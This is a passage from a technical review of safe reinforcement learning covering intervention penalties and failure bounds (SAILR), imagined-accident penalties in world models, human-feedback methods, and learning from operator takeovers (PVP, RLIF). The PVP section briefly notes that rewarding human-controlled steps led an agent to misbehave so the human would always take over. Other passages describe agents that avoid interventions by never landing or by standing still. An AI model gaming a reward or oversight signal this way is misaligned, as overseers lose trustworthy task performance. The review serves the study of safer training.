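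The limit on failures is useful only if the agent is very close to optimal, because it adds ε, which measures return on a scale of up to 100, to a probability. With an ε of 0.05, the agent can fall short of the best return by only 1/2,000 of that scale. Most researchers would consider a shortfall of 1 point excellent, but it makes the limit on the failure probability exceed 1, which is useless. Deep reinforcement learning also gives no way to calculate ε, since nobody knows the best possible return in a complicated problem.

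In theory, a larger penalty reduces the additional failure probability. For a penalty of size R, that probability is ε/R, and the factor in the second limit becomes R + 1/(1 − γ). With a penalty of −100 and γ = 0.99, an agent 1 point short of the best return has an additional failure probability of 0.01, and the factor rises from 101 to 200. But a larger penalty makes it harder for a network to get within 1 point of the best return, because the returns in its training data vary much more from run to run.

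### Why the best policy never triggers the safeguard

The proof takes a policy that sometimes proposes blocked actions and changes it to pick an allowed action each time instead. The changed policy still takes every allowed action at least as often as before, and no step has a negative reward, so it loses no reward. It also never incurs the penalty, so its return in the surrogate problem is higher than the original policy's. An optimal policy can't be improved this way, so it never triggers the safeguard. This part of the proof works for any negative penalty.

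The argument works only if every state has at least one allowed action. Wagener and colleagues call a set of blocked actions *partial* if it meets this condition. The advantage rule always meets it as long as the backup policy uses the same actions as the agent, because the least risky action in a state cannot be riskier than the backup policy's choice, so its advantage is never above zero. If the backup policy has an action the agent lacks, such as pressing an emergency stop, the designer has to check the condition separately.

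The paper's appendix gives an example where the condition fails. From the first state, the agent can go to a trap for a reward of 1 or to a harmless state for a reward of 0. In the trap, every action leads to an accident, so the safeguard blocks them all. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of −1, entering the trap is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, while going to the harmless state is worth 0. The best surrogate policy therefore enters the trap, and without the safeguard it has an accident every time.

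A penalty of −2 would fix this particular problem, but discounting can make any fixed penalty too small. If the agent collects its reward of 1 immediately and the blocked actions come 460 steps later, a penalty of −100 is worth only −0.98 when the agent decides, so it still chooses the trap.

*ROSARL* (2023) contains a related theorem about penalties for accidents that actually happen. It covers tasks in which every run ends in a final state and some final states are unsafe. Each task has a threshold for the penalty on unsafe endings. If the penalty is harsher than the threshold, every optimal policy makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. If it is milder, no optimal policy does. SAILR with the advantage rule does not need such a threshold, because the agent always has an allowed alternative.

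### From blocked proposals to accidents

The next part of the proof compares the same policy with and without its safeguard. An unprotected run can end in failure in two ways. The policy may fail without ever taking an action that the safeguard would have blocked, in which case the safeguard would not have prevented the accident. Or the policy takes such an action at some point. The proof counts every run of this kind as a failure, even if nothing bad happens afterwards. This gives:

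failures without the safeguard ≤ failures with the safeguard + runs with a blocked proposal

Because of this pessimistic count, the proof requires no assumptions about how the policy behaves after a blocked action. The agent may then reach states that its training data never contained, where its network could output anything. The guarantee limits how often the agent reaches those states from its usual starting states, but not what it does in them.

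The penalty lowers a policy's return by at least the probability that the policy triggers the safeguard, so a policy within ε of the best return triggers it with probability at most ε. With the safeguard on, no action the agent takes is riskier than handing over to the backup policy, so the protected agent is at least as safe as the backup policy from the start of a run.

Engineers can also use the inequality without knowing ε, because they can measure both terms on its right-hand side with the safeguard on. The inequality also holds without discounting for runs of any fixed length. Engineers can therefore freeze the policy, run it many times and count the runs with an intervention or an accident. If 1,000 runs had neither, for example, they could be 95 per cent confident that the unprotected policy fails in less than 0.3 per cent of runs. The test requires no accidents, but its result applies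 only to the same environment and distribution of starting states.

### How accurate the risk estimate has to be

In practice the risk estimate is rarely exact. The full theorem allows for errors, provided that the estimate is *admissible*. Its values must lie between 0 and γ, and in every safe state it must satisfy

Q̄(s, a) + σ ≥ γ × average of Q̄(s′, μ)

where s′ is the next state and an unsafe next state counts as 1. If σ is zero, the estimate may exaggerate the risk but never understate it. A positive σ allows it to be a little too optimistic at each step. The limit on failures then becomes

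failure probability ≤ Q̄(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

The middle term accounts for the small risk that each accepted action can add, which accumulates over the run. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies σ and η by 100. A threshold of 0.001 can therefore raise the failure probability by as much as 0.1, and a threshold of 0.01 can raise it by as much as 1, which leaves no guarantee.

Errors in a learned risk estimate have the same effect. If a network differs from an exact estimate by at most 0.001, σ can be as high as 0.00199, and the limit rises by about 0.2. The network must also achieve this accuracy for every action in every safe state, including those missing from its training data.

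Wagener and colleagues describe several ways to improve the estimate. If the designer has several backup policies with admissible estimates, the software can use the lowest estimate for each action and let the backup choose the action with the lowest value. Planning k steps ahead with an accurate model also improves an estimate, because it multiplies σ by γᵏ. When the discount factor is high, σ falls slowly, and 16 steps at γ = 0.99 reduce it by only 15 per cent.

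### An average over starting states

The failure probability in the theorem is an average over the states in which episodes start. A limit of 0.06 permits a policy that fails immediately from one starting state in 20 and has a 0.01 risk of failure from the others, because the average is then 0.0595. The theorem provides no limit if someone puts the robot down, or a gust of wind pushes it, somewhere no training episode began.

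*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee that covers individual states, but only for an agent that keeps its safety filter. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if that action could take the agent out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. The agent learns from naive records and doesn't know about the filter. If the learned policy is within ε of the best return from every state in the set, the policy and filter together are also within ε of the best safe policy and never cause a failure.

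This result has no loss term like the one in SAILR, because a perfect filter never blocks the best safe policy. But the naive record gives the agent no reason to avoid unsafe proposals. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend using the same filter in training and deployment.

### Tests on a point robot and a half-cheetah

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with PPO on two simulated tasks. In one, a point-shaped robot earned reward for moving fast along a circle but had to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. In the other, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a certain height range.

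| | Point robot | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Safe range | Within 2.5 units of the centre line, on a circle of radius 5 | Height between 0.4 and 1 |
| Backup policy | Brakes to a stop | Plans 16 steps ahead to keep the height in range |
| Threshold η | 0 with a model, 0.08 with a network | 0.2 |
| Penalty | −2 | −0.1 |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 8 |

They compared it with three methods that treat safety as a limit on the average number of failures: constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a primal-dual method that adjusts the weight of failures during training, and a version of that method with a learned filter for risky actions.

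On the point robot, SAILR had fewer violations in training than all three, and its policies were safer and earned more reward when run without intervention. On the half-cheetah, it reduced training violations by orders of magnitude, and its final policies earned about as much reward as those from CPO. The policies trained with the planning backup were consistently safe without it.

Wagener and colleagues also tried a simpler safeguard on the half-cheetah. It predicted the height one step ahead and ended the episode if the prediction fell outside a slightly narrower range. No violations occurred in training, but the resulting policies were consistently unsafe in deployment. The researchers think the blocked actions probably did not form a partial set. If the body is already rising too fast, for example, every available action may take it out of range on the next step, just as every action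 in the trap leads to an accident.

The inequality for blocked proposals suggests that counting interventions would have revealed this failure before deployment. Since the protected agent had no accidents, the unprotected policy could fail no more often than it proposed blocked actions. A policy that failed consistently without the safeguard must therefore have triggered it regularly.

On the half-cheetah, larger penalties made the deployed policies safer but reduced their return. Any nonzero penalty was enough for the agent to learn to be safe with the planning safeguard, but the penalty had to be fairly large with the simple one. Both results fit the theory about partial sets.

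### How far the experiments support the theorem

Most of the successful agents trained under conditions the theorem doesn't cover. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.08 adds 8 to the limit on the failure probability, and a threshold of 0.2 adds 20. An intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter limit, but with a backup risk of 0.01 it still allows failure probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95 at those thresholds. The rewards were also outside the range the theorem assumes. By the formula in the appendix, the point robot could earn up to 10 per step and received a negative reward for going round the circle the wrong way.

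In the main experiments, the safeguard used a *shaped cost* rather than an estimate of the probability of failure itself. This cost rises gradually as the agent approaches the unsafe region, so the safeguard intervened earlier. When the researchers removed the shaping in a further test on the point robot, only one of the three versions of SAILR, the one with an accurate model, still combined high returns with safe training. That version also had a threshold of zero, so it came closest to meeting the theorem's conditions.

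Of the other two versions, one used a neural network and the other used a model with the wrong mass. This model assumed the robot weighed half as much as it did and could therefore brake twice as hard. From its top speed of 2, the real robot needs about 2 units of distance to stop, but the model predicted 1. Without the shaped cost, violations accumulated during training, and the policy's return and safety both deteriorated. The shaped cost prevented most of this by adding a safety margin, which suggests that the margin contributed more to the good results than the formal guarantee did.

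### Later work on the same problem

Later researchers have extended parts of SAILR, but none appears to have published a tighter limit on the failures of the unprotected policy. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) deals with states that have no allowed action. Its agent may choose only actions that a statistical estimate rates as safe with high probability. If the agent reaches a state with no such action, the software makes an emergency stop and penalises the action that led there. Unlike a blocked proposal, this action was carried out and was safe in itself.

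The penalty grows as the estimate becomes more certain. Its size is a constant divided by the smallest uncertainty among the actions in a state where none is allowed. With a constant of 1, an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a penalty of −2, and an uncertainty of 0.01 gives −100. The penalties are therefore mild early in training, when the estimate is still uncertain and many stops are false alarms. As the estimate improves, the software recalculates the old penalties in the agent's memory, so a false alarm doesn't have to distort the policy permanently. The safety guarantee of Wachi and colleagues applies only while the agent is limited to the approved actions.

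SAILR assumes that the agent also receives a reward for its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, examine agents that receive −1 for an intervention and 0 for everything else. The best policy then never triggers an intervention, if any such policy exists. This holds even if some states have no allowed action, because there is no task reward that could outweigh the penalty for entering them. But many useless policies score equally well. In one example, a supervisor stops a spacecraft whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground and never landed. Pronovost and colleagues solve this by keeping the new policy close to an earlier one that already encodes some knowledge of the task.

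In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) train simulated walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over when the robot leaves a region around its upright posture. They describe SAILR as the closest earlier work and criticise it for training the policy on both its own steps and the backup's. This criticism doesn't seem to fit the surrogate problem, which ends the agent's record at the first intervention. Their method keeps the whole run but leaves the recovery steps out of the main policy update. It doesn't penalise the policy for triggering the recovery controller. Instead, the policy learns to imitate the controller's actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded.

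Their theorem limits the difference in return with and without the recovery controller:

difference ≤ 2 × largest reward/(1 − γ)² × share of time outside the region

The share refers to the policy running alone, so nobody can observe it during protected training. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem allows a difference of up to 20 points if the share is 0.1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the limit is no lower than the largest possible difference. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't limit the number of falls.

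They did, however, test their policies with the recovery controller switched off. The most informative case is the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose recovery controller succeeded in only 70 to 91 per cent of attempts. They compared their method with ordinary PPO and with two earlier methods they had adapted to PPO. One essentially used the naive record, and the other used the penalised record with a penalty of 1. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

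| Method on the Ant | Reward in training | Falls in training | Reward with recovery off |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 259 | 37,600 | 299 |
| Naive record | 76 | 51,987 | 83 |
| Penalised record | 70 | 55,202 | 70 |
| SafeExplorer | 2,698 | 866 | 3,124 |

With an unreliable recovery controller, both ways of recording its actions as the agent's led to more falls than training without recovery, and the penalty did not help. The SafeExplorer policies earned more reward without recovery than in training, but still fell an average of 90 times in the tests, compared with 939 for ordinary PPO. On a simulated Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, SafeExplorer still used the recovery controller in about 5 per cent of steps at the end of training and earned less reward without it. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore treat the recovery controller as a permanent part of the robot.

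## Penalties on futures imagined by a learned model

The rover's one-step simulation in *Neural Simplex Architecture* ended before the crash. The methods below use neural networks, trained on recorded experience, to predict how the environment responds over several steps. The agent's training then includes accidents that happen only in these predictions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) presents a method of this kind called SMBPO (safe model-based policy optimisation). No safeguard stops the agent's actions from reaching the real environment, so its safety depends entirely on what it has learned from penalties.

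### Ten imagined steps at a time

The engineer supplies a test for violations, such as whether a robot has fallen over, but doesn't have to identify the *irrecoverable* states, in which the agent can no longer avoid a violation. These correspond to the lost states of the water-tank shield.

Training starts with data from random actions and then repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays an episode in the real environment, and the software stores every transition.
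2. Several neural networks, called an *ensemble*, train on all the stored transitions to predict the next state and the reward. They start from different random weights, so their predictions differ slightly.
3. The software picks a real state from the data and lets the current policy act from there for ten imagined steps. At each step, a randomly chosen network predicts the result.
4. If an imagined state is a violation, the software assigns it a large negative value in place of any future reward.
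5. The policy trains with soft actor-critic on a mixture of one-tenth real and nine-tenths imagined transitions.

The imagined runs are short because each prediction is the input for the next one, so a small early error can become a large one later. But a run that is too short would stop in an irrecoverable state before the crash, and the agent's value estimate for that state could be far too high, as with the rover's simulated state. The run should therefore be at least as long as the longest possible delay between a fatal action and the violation, which for a car is the time it needs to stop.

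### A penalty that grows with the delay

The delay also affects how large the penalty has to be. In the trap example from the previous section, a penalty of −100 had almost no effect because it came 460 steps after the decision. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large a penalty is enough for tasks where the delay has a known limit.

Suppose that a violation follows at most H steps after the fatal action, and that every reward lies between r_min and r_max. From the violation onwards, the agent receives −C at every step, forever. At best, a fatal action earns the highest reward for H steps and then −C forever. At worst, a safe action earns the lowest reward forever. The fatal action is therefore worth less than any safe one if

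[r_max (1 − γᴴ) − C γᴴ] / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ)

Solving this for C gives the paper's condition:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

A car that drives at 20 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s² and makes four decisions per second needs 2.5 seconds, or 10 decisions, to stop, so H is 10. If its rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, then γ¹⁰ is 0.904 and C must be greater than 2/0.904 − 1 = 1.21. With C = 1.3, a fatal action is worth at most 9.6 − 117.6 = −108, while a safe one is worth at least −100. A penalty of 1.3 at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of 1.3/(1 − 0.99) = 130, so SMBPO would give the violation a value of −130.

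The paper counts H from the first irrecoverable state, which is one step after the fatal action. This makes the exponent too small by one, but correcting it only raises the minimum in this example from 1.21 to 1.23.

The next table shows the minimum for longer delays, with the same rewards and discount factor.

| Longest delay H | Minimum C per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
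| 10 | 1.21 | 121 |
| 50 | 2.31 | 231 |
| 100 | 4.46 | 446 |
| 460 | 203 | about 20,300 |

With no delay, the condition matches the earlier rule that a terminal penalty must be below the lowest possible return. With a delay of 460 steps, the penalty is 200 times as large and would probably distort a network's other estimates. The method therefore works best on tasks where accidents soon follow mistakes. SMBPO calculates C from the highest and lowest rewards it has seen so far, but the designer still has to guess the longest delay.

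The condition guarantees safe choices only if the agent knows the true value of every action, which requires a perfect model. For imperfect models, Thomas and colleagues prove a weaker result. The model predicts a set of possible next states that must always include the true one, and the agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If at least one action still has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ) (−100 for the car), the agent chooses a safe action. Far from the recorded data, the sets may have to be so large that no action meets this requirement.

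The researchers tested a program that averaged over the networks instead of using the worst prediction, so the proof doesn't cover the tested agents. Averaging worked better, probably because using the worst prediction made the agent too cautious to explore.

### Fewer falls, but not none

The tests used four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward: a one-legged hopper, a half-cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. A violation is a fall or, for the half-cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The standard hopper, ant and humanoid tasks give a bonus for every step without a fall. The researchers removed this bonus so that the agents would not learn safety from the reward alone.

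The experiments compared SMBPO with MBPO, which is the same algorithm with C set to 0, and with a version of MBPO that still received the bonus. They also included four methods that learn to estimate risk from experience without a model of the environment. One of these, Recovery RL, switches to a learned recovery policy when it predicts danger. Each method had five training runs per task.

SMBPO earned at least as much reward as the four model-free methods, with a fraction of their violations. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations. Thomas and colleagues plot the violations but give no exact counts. When they set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

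The imagined penalties reduced real violations but did not eliminate them. Some are hard to avoid because the method begins with random actions and an untrained model can't predict danger. SMBPO has no safeguard, so every violation is also a failure of the unprotected policy. However, the totals include early training, so they don't measure how often the finished policy fails.

### People judge behaviour that never happened

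SMBPO needs an engineer to write a test for violations, but for many tasks it is easier to recognise unsafe behaviour than to define it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) therefore presents ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), a method in which a person judges imagined behaviour.

ReQueST first trains a model of the environment on recorded behaviour. It uses this model to generate *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions), and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Each label stands for a fixed reward, and a second set of networks, the *reward model*, learns to predict the labels. The agent starts acting in the real environment only after the person is satisfied with the reward model.

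To make good use of the person's time, the software searches for four kinds of trajectories:

- those on which the networks in the reward model disagree most;
- those with the highest predicted reward, because the person can then correct any bad behaviour that the reward model has mistaken for good;
- those with the lowest predicted reward, because ordinary data contain few unsafe states;
- those that differ most from the trajectories the person has already labelled.

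The search maximises a score for one of these properties plus λ times the logarithm of the trajectory's probability under the environment model. A high λ keeps the trajectory realistic, while λ = 0 allows it to include states that the agent could not have reached in the training environment.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a square map with a trap in the upper right corner. The agent started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner during the test. With λ = 0, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods collected labels only for behaviour in the real training environment, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. The researchers had designed this task so that unrealistic trajectories would help, but in a car-racing game with image input,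 the most realistic trajectories worked best. A program with access to the true rewards supplied all the labels, so these tests don't show how well people can judge imagined behaviour.

### Apples on a platform without walls

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent moves around a 3D platform and has to eat three apples, one of which is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the platform has no walls, so the agent can fall off.

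Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the environment and recorded about 15,000 trajectories for the environment model. They had instructions not to fall off, but some did. Labelling the imagined clips took another ten hours. Contractors drew curves that showed how well the agent was doing at each moment, instead of choosing between three labels. They gave the lowest value whenever the agent got too close to the edge. They drew 500 curves for random behaviour and 200 for behaviour that the reward model rated as especially good or bad.

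This agent plans its actions instead of following a trained policy. It imagines 128 random plans of 100 steps each, carries out the first 50 actions of the plan with the highest predicted reward, and then plans again. It therefore still uses the learned penalties after training.

For comparison, the researchers trained R2D2, a form of deep Q-learning, with the true rewards. With a penalty of −1 for falling, it learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. With a penalty of −5 or −10, it failed to learn the task. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors. The trained ReQueST agent made very few safety errors and ate two apples on average. An agent that acted at random ate one apple on average and fell in about half of its episodes.

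In another version, the environment transmitted the reward to the agent through the distance between two red blocks. R2D2 pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and hardly learned the real task. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the real task. This agent still touched the blocks sometimes, and it committed more violations than in the cliff-edge version.

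### A model that has never seen an accident

SMBPO and ReQueST both need a model that predicts danger accurately, but a careful agent or contractor collects little data about dangerous situations. If the model wrongly predicts that a car will stop in time, the imagined run contains no crash and the agent receives no penalty. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward makes this worse, because it favours plans whose danger the model fails to predict. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that errors in a learned model can carry over to planners trained on its predictions. SMBPO can correct such an error after a real accident, because the accident becomes part of its training data.

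Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the environment model needs accidents in its training data. They removed every recording that contained a violation, trained a new environment model, collected new curves and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as before, probably because the contractors had marked the whole area near the edge as bad, so the environment model did not have to predict the fall itself.

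This works only if warning signs are visible before the accident. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor. The situation is safe until the gripper opens, and then it is too late. They suggest collecting data with plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises to porcelain.

In principle, engineers could also use the learned model to test a finished agent before deployment, but the models in this study weren't accurate enough for that. Apples flickered in and out of the predictions, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours.

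### Ensembles that agree on a wrong prediction

One remedy is to treat disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of danger, since networks tend to disagree about situations that are rare in their training data. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this in *When World Models Lie* using *world models*, a common name for learned environment models, especially those that predict a compressed version of the camera image. They used the predictions in safeguards for robots in operation, not in training penalties, but undetected prediction errors are a problem for both.

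Each safeguard learned from imagined runs to estimate the lowest safety margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can. A negative estimate means that an accident is inevitable. This method doesn't need a penalty large enough to outweigh the task reward. However, the training formula includes a discount factor, γ, so the estimate can still miss an inevitable accident if it is far enough away. For example, if safe states have a margin of 1, accidents have a margin of −1 and γ is 0.99, the estimate is positive when the accident is 69 or more steps away.

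In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. All the networks had learned from the same data, which included no slippery zone, so they made similar wrong predictions.

The ensemble did better with a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm jerked, the safeguard flagged the movement as unfamiliar and prevented many failures. It responded too weakly when the camera images arrived late, probably because the old images still looked familiar. Ensembles therefore seem better at detecting unfamiliar actions than at detecting that a familiar action now has a different result.

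Cao and Bansal's safeguard compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. When recent errors are large, it covers a wider range of possible states and evaluates the next action against the worst of them. With delayed images, it prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other safeguards. However, this pessimism caused the robot to leave more tasks unfinished in simulation when the world model no longer matched the environment. The safeguard has no formal guarantee of safety, and it can react only after a prediction has been wrong.

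A penalty on an imagined accident can't be checked directly against what would have happened, because nobody observes that outcome. Feedback from real steps can still help set the size of the penalty. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a sufficiently conservative penalty guarantees safety, then adjusts the penalty using feedback from the environment to make the approach practical.

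### Acting out accidents inside the model

Researchers now use world models in many kinds of safe reinforcement learning. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes SafeDreamer, which combines a world model with a Lagrangian method that adjusts the weight of safety penalties during training. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) uses a learned model for both planning and policy training. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies imagined experience to agents in which one policy sets goals for another. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

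In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) build on ReQueST with DROPJ, a method that includes unsafe data. They trained its world model on 600 recorded drives in a car-racing game, mostly careful but with some deliberate mistakes. For real machines, they suggest getting unsafe data from controlled accidents, such as letting a vehicle roll gently into a foam barrier.

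A person then drives inside the world model and leaves the road on purpose. Five minutes of this driving was enough to replace ReQueST's search, which took more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip. The person then compares pairs of imagined clips and labels each clip safe or unsafe. If only one clip in a pair is safe, the preference for it has more weight in training than a preference for faster driving.

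After 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone, though it also earned less reward. The method tolerated labelling errors in up to about 10 per cent of the comparisons that involved an unsafe clip, but became unsafe above 15 per cent.

Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero unsafe states during training, compared with about 50,000 steps on the grass for an agent that learned in the game itself. The zero covers only the agent's actions, not the mistakes people made while recording the drives. The researchers also didn't train a version without those mistakes, so it isn't clear how much the unsafe data helped. Rahtz and colleagues tested this more directly and found no significant benefit from such data in an environment where people could see the danger in advance.

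A world model can still be unreliable when a large share of its training data is unsafe. Cao and Bansal trained one on 1,286 failed attempts and 1,714 safe ones by a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In one of their examples, a safeguard that relied on this model intervened only after the vase had tipped too far to save.

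## Robots whose operators take over

A human supervisor can react too late. The overseer of the Atari agent saw every proposed action before it took effect, but a robot that makes five or ten decisions per second is too fast for that. Its operator can only take control when something looks wrong. *MILE* (2025) therefore models the operator as taking over when they expect the robot to fail, without having seen the action it has just chosen.

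A takeover is only indirect evidence about what the robot was about to do. *Proxy value propagation* (PVP) gives a low value to the proposed action that the operator overrode. RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) penalises the last step the robot carried out before the takeover.

### A low value for the overridden proposal

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe a method they first presented in 2023. The robot's policy keeps computing proposals while the operator is in control, so the software can store two actions for each of these steps: the operator's action e, which the robot executes, and the robot's own proposal b, which it doesn't. The environment provides no reward. The network that estimates action values learns by minimising

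[Q(s, e) − 1]² + [Q(s, b) + 1]² + [Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)]²

The first term pulls the value of the operator's action towards +1, and the second pulls the value of the robot's proposed action towards −1. The software averages both over the steps under human control. Only the second term concerns an action that was never executed. The third term covers every executed action a, whoever chose it. It is the Q-learning correction with a reward of zero, a form of *temporal-difference learning*, and it spreads the labelled values to states where nobody intervened.

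If an operator takes over from the robot at the cliff edge, the detour gets a value of about 1 and the shortcut gets −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step that led to the edge then has a value of 0.9.

Peng and colleagues explain that they could not simply give the proposal a reward of −1, because nobody knows which state it would have led to. The terminal penalty record avoids this problem by ending the episode at the proposal. With p = −1, it gives the proposal the same target as the second term.

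They tried giving each step under human control a reward of +1, but the policy learned nothing useful. They explain that the agent could earn the most reward by misbehaving so that the human always took control. With a discount factor of 0.99, permanent human control would earn a total discounted reward of 100. A label of +1 on the value itself doesn't accumulate over steps.

The method labels every proposal the robot makes during a takeover as bad, including those the operator would have agreed with. If the robot proposes exactly what the operator does, the first two terms pull the same estimate towards +1 and −1, and their sum is smallest when the estimate is 0. A long takeover can therefore weaken what the robot learns about good actions.

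### Training a driver in 40,000 steps

The main test of PVP used MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic and obstacles. A person supervised the car with a keyboard and could take over at any time. Peng and colleagues then tested the policies on 50 road scenes not used in training, with no human supervising. Two of the comparison methods, HG-DAgger and IWR, imitate the operator's corrections but don't penalise the proposed actions that the operator overrode. A third, TD3, learned without an operator from the simulator's rewards, which included a penalty for crashes.

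| Method | Training steps (human-controlled) | Crashes in training | Test episodes that reached the destination | Crashes per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 40,000 (14,600) | 77 | 85.7% | 0.90 |
| PVP without the third term | 40,500 (13,500) | 70 | 22.0% | 1.28 |
| IWR | 45,000 (35,800) | 52 | 46.5% | 1.46 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 (39,000) | 56 | 4.5% | 1.98 |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 (0) | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |
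| Human driver | — | — | 97% | 0.39 |

PVP had a small fraction of TD3's crashes during training and reached the destination more often. But its finished policy crashed almost twice as often as TD3's and more than twice as often as the human driver. One plausible reason is that dangerous driving and clumsy driving both got the label −1, because Peng and colleagues told participants to intervene if they saw danger or a traffic violation, or if they would have driven differently.

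The reported figures come from the best version of each policy saved during training, which makes them somewhat optimistic. None of the ablations in MetaDrive or in CARLA, another driving simulator, removed only the −1 label on the proposal, so they don't isolate its effect. They made other changes, for example removing the third term or changing how the software stored and sampled the data.

To limit forgetting, PVP draws half of each training batch from steps under human control, however rare those steps have become, much as the fear model drew half of its examples from dangerous states. In an ablation without this rule, success in CARLA fell from 73 to 33 per cent.

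PVP also has a formal guarantee, but it covers only the human and the agent together during training, not the agent acting alone afterwards. If the human overlooks a bad action with probability κ, makes a bad correction with probability ε and is in control for a share ψ of the time, the discounted number of bad actions is at most (κ + εψ)/(1 − γ).

### Seven minutes with a delivery robot

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) applied the method to two real robots, a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2. They added a term that makes the policy imitate the operator's actions directly. Each robot trained from scratch for 2,000 steps at five steps per second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and each session took less than 15 minutes in total.

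In the first task, the delivery robot had to drive along a corridor using only camera and depth images. Peng and colleagues compared its policy with one that imitated about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations, and tested each skill 20 times. A collision counted as a failure.

| Skill | Imitation alone | With takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
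| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

In the second task, the robots had to follow a person without coming closer than 1 m. The Go2 succeeded in every trial, including 20 in which the person turned sharply at the start, which nobody had done during training. The imitation policy failed all 20. The researchers suggest that the demonstrations it learned from rarely showed the robot losing sight of the person, whereas the robot under supervision did lose sight of the person and the operator corrected it.

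These are good results for policies that act on their own, but weaker evidence about rare accidents, since a policy that fails one time in 20 has a 36 per cent chance of passing all 20 trials. The comparison also changed both the data source and the learning algorithm, so it doesn't show how much the low value for overridden proposals contributed to the results.

### The start of a takeover as a penalty

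Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, need only the moment of the takeover. If the operator intervenes at step t, the software stores the robot's previous step with a reward of −1:

(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, −1, sₜ)

All other steps get a reward of 0, including those the operator controls. The penalised action really happened and led to the recorded next state, so this is not a virtual transition. The data excludes the proposal that the operator overrode at step t.

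At the cliff, RLIF would therefore penalise the step onto the edge and teach the robot to take the inland road. PVP would give that step a value of 0.9, and nothing in PVP would teach the robot to prefer a road where nobody needs to intervene. But if a gust of wind pushed the robot to the edge, only PVP would record the shortcut as something to avoid. The RLIF robot would learn about the detour from the operator but nothing about the shortcut, as with the executed-action record.

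RLIF's only reward is the penalty for interventions, so the operator has to intervene for poor progress as well as for danger. Otherwise the robot could avoid every penalty by standing still, like the spacecraft that never landed. Luo and colleagues assume that the operator intervenes with a high probability β, such as 0.95, when the operator's own action would be better than the robot's by more than a margin δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise. The operator judges the actions with a *reference* value function, which may belong to a much better policy than the one the operator can carry out. For example, a person may see that a robot is holding a tool badly without being able to steer it any better.

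Under this assumption, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on the learned policy's loss of return compared with the best possible policy:

loss ≤ min(loss of the reference policy, loss of the operator's policy) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here ε measures how often the learned policy chooses a different action from the operator's policy or the reference policy, whichever it differs from more. Suppose the operator's return is 30 points below the best return and the reference policy's is 3 points below it. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 3 + 2 = 5 points, so the robot can become much better than its operator. For DAgger, a standard method of imitating an expert's corrections, the limit is 32 points.

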